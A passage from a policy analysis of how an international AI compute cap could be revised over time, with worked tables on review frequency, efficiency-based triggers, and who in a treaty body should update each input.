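An early review reduces the loss from setting the cap too low only if the reviewers can tell that it was too low. They may not be able to, because they learn little from safe training runs far below the compute level where danger is likely to begin. Such runs would probably be safe wherever danger begins.

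Let q be the chance that each yearly review establishes that a low cap can safely rise, and suppose the cap expires after five years in any case. A cap that is too low then lasts, on average, for

(1 − (1 − q)⁵) / q years

With algorithms held fixed, the worked case becomes:

| Chance that a review finds enough evidence (q) | Average years at a cap that is too low | R | Cap (log10 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
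| 100% | 1.0 | 20 | 24.7 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 10.3 | 25.3 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 5.9 | 25.9 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 4 | 26.3 |

If reviewers learn nothing, their meetings are no reason for a lower cap.

A record of safe runs is the easiest evidence to get, and it can justify some increase. Suppose nobody had ever trained above 24.66, the exact cap for R = 20, and a year of training up to that level did no harm. Removing the probability below 24.66 raises the best cap to 25.35. But those runs used last year's algorithms, so the cap must then be lowered to account for a year's progress. Threefold progress brings it down to 24.88, still slightly above 24.66, while tenfold progress brings it down to 24.35. If algorithms improve more than about fivefold a year, the treaty's cap has to fall even after a year without harm.

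Raising the cap on this evidence alone also lets the risk accumulate. Each review carries a 4.8% chance of overshooting, and over five years the cumulative chance is 22%, slightly more than the 20% for a single five-year cap. Small steps still help if the first dangerous models do limited harm that people notice, because the treaty's members can then stop raising the cap.

To do better, reviewers need evidence they can gather without approaching the danger. MIRI suggests that a halt could supply some. If research restrictions froze algorithms and data, forecasters might be able to use scaling laws to make reliable predictions about larger runs. Evaluators could also use the halt to study existing models. Better safety methods can also lower the chance that an overshoot leads to catastrophe, which reduces R and justifies a higher cap even if nobody learns more about the onset. Pachocki's "common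 limits" apply this principle by tying each increase to better monitoring.

### A procedure for revision

Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to change during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The proposal keeps the number of parties needed for an amendment small so that the agreement can respond quickly.

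Al Ramiah and colleagues propose convening an expert panel regularly and giving regulators the power to act fast, following the example of the European Commission, which can update the AI Act's compute threshold without a full vote of Parliament. They also suggest changing the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They would measure performance with a broad set of capability tests and include a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise.

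That trigger fits the critical-fractile rule well. If runs near the cap can reach the same score with a third of the compute, the cap should fall to a third of its level. The panel should leave out distilled models, or count the compute of the models they learned from, so that they don't push the cap too low. Expected loss changes little near the best cap, so the panel could act each time the accumulated gain reaches a factor of three. It would then lower the cap every year if efficiency improves threefold a year, every six months if it improves tenfold, and every four or five months if it improves 20-fold. A yearly conference of governments would be too slow, so the treaty should make these reductions automatic.

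*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, proposes a different feedback loop for American companies. Each company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on serving customers, perhaps 70%, and another on safety research that it publishes, perhaps 25%. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models with an index, ideally including some private tests, and adjust the minimum shares in response. These rules limit how a company divides its compute, not the size of a training run, but the same measurements could be used to adjust a cap. A capability index reflects the combined gains from data, algorithms and post-training, but only after someone has made them.

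Records of how companies use compute could give earlier warning. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for outside auditors to verify. They think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If the share of compute going to capabilities research rose sharply, the panel could bring its next review forward. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories, where they could check measurements of unreleased models.

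A treaty could divide the work of revision as follows, so that each finding changes only the input it bears on.

| Finding | Who makes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs near the cap need less compute for the same capability | Technical body, by training standard models at several sizes | The mean falls |
| Estimates of the rate of progress move further apart | Expert panel | The standard deviation rises |
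| An existing model turns out to have a dangerous ability | Independent evaluators | Probability moves to lower levels of compute |
| Better safeguards make catastrophe less likely after an overshoot | Independent risk assessors | R falls |
| The next review moves to a later date | Executive Council | R falls, but the cap has to allow for more progress |

Because overshooting may be irreversible, reductions should take effect as soon as the technical body reports its finding, while increases should require a decision by the council. But if the council seldom agrees to an increase, a cap that is too low will last for years, and negotiators who expect this should use the longer period when they calculate R. Companies with idle data centres will also press for a higher cap whatever the evidence shows, so a planned revision may not follow the evidence unless governments agree on the formula in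 advance.
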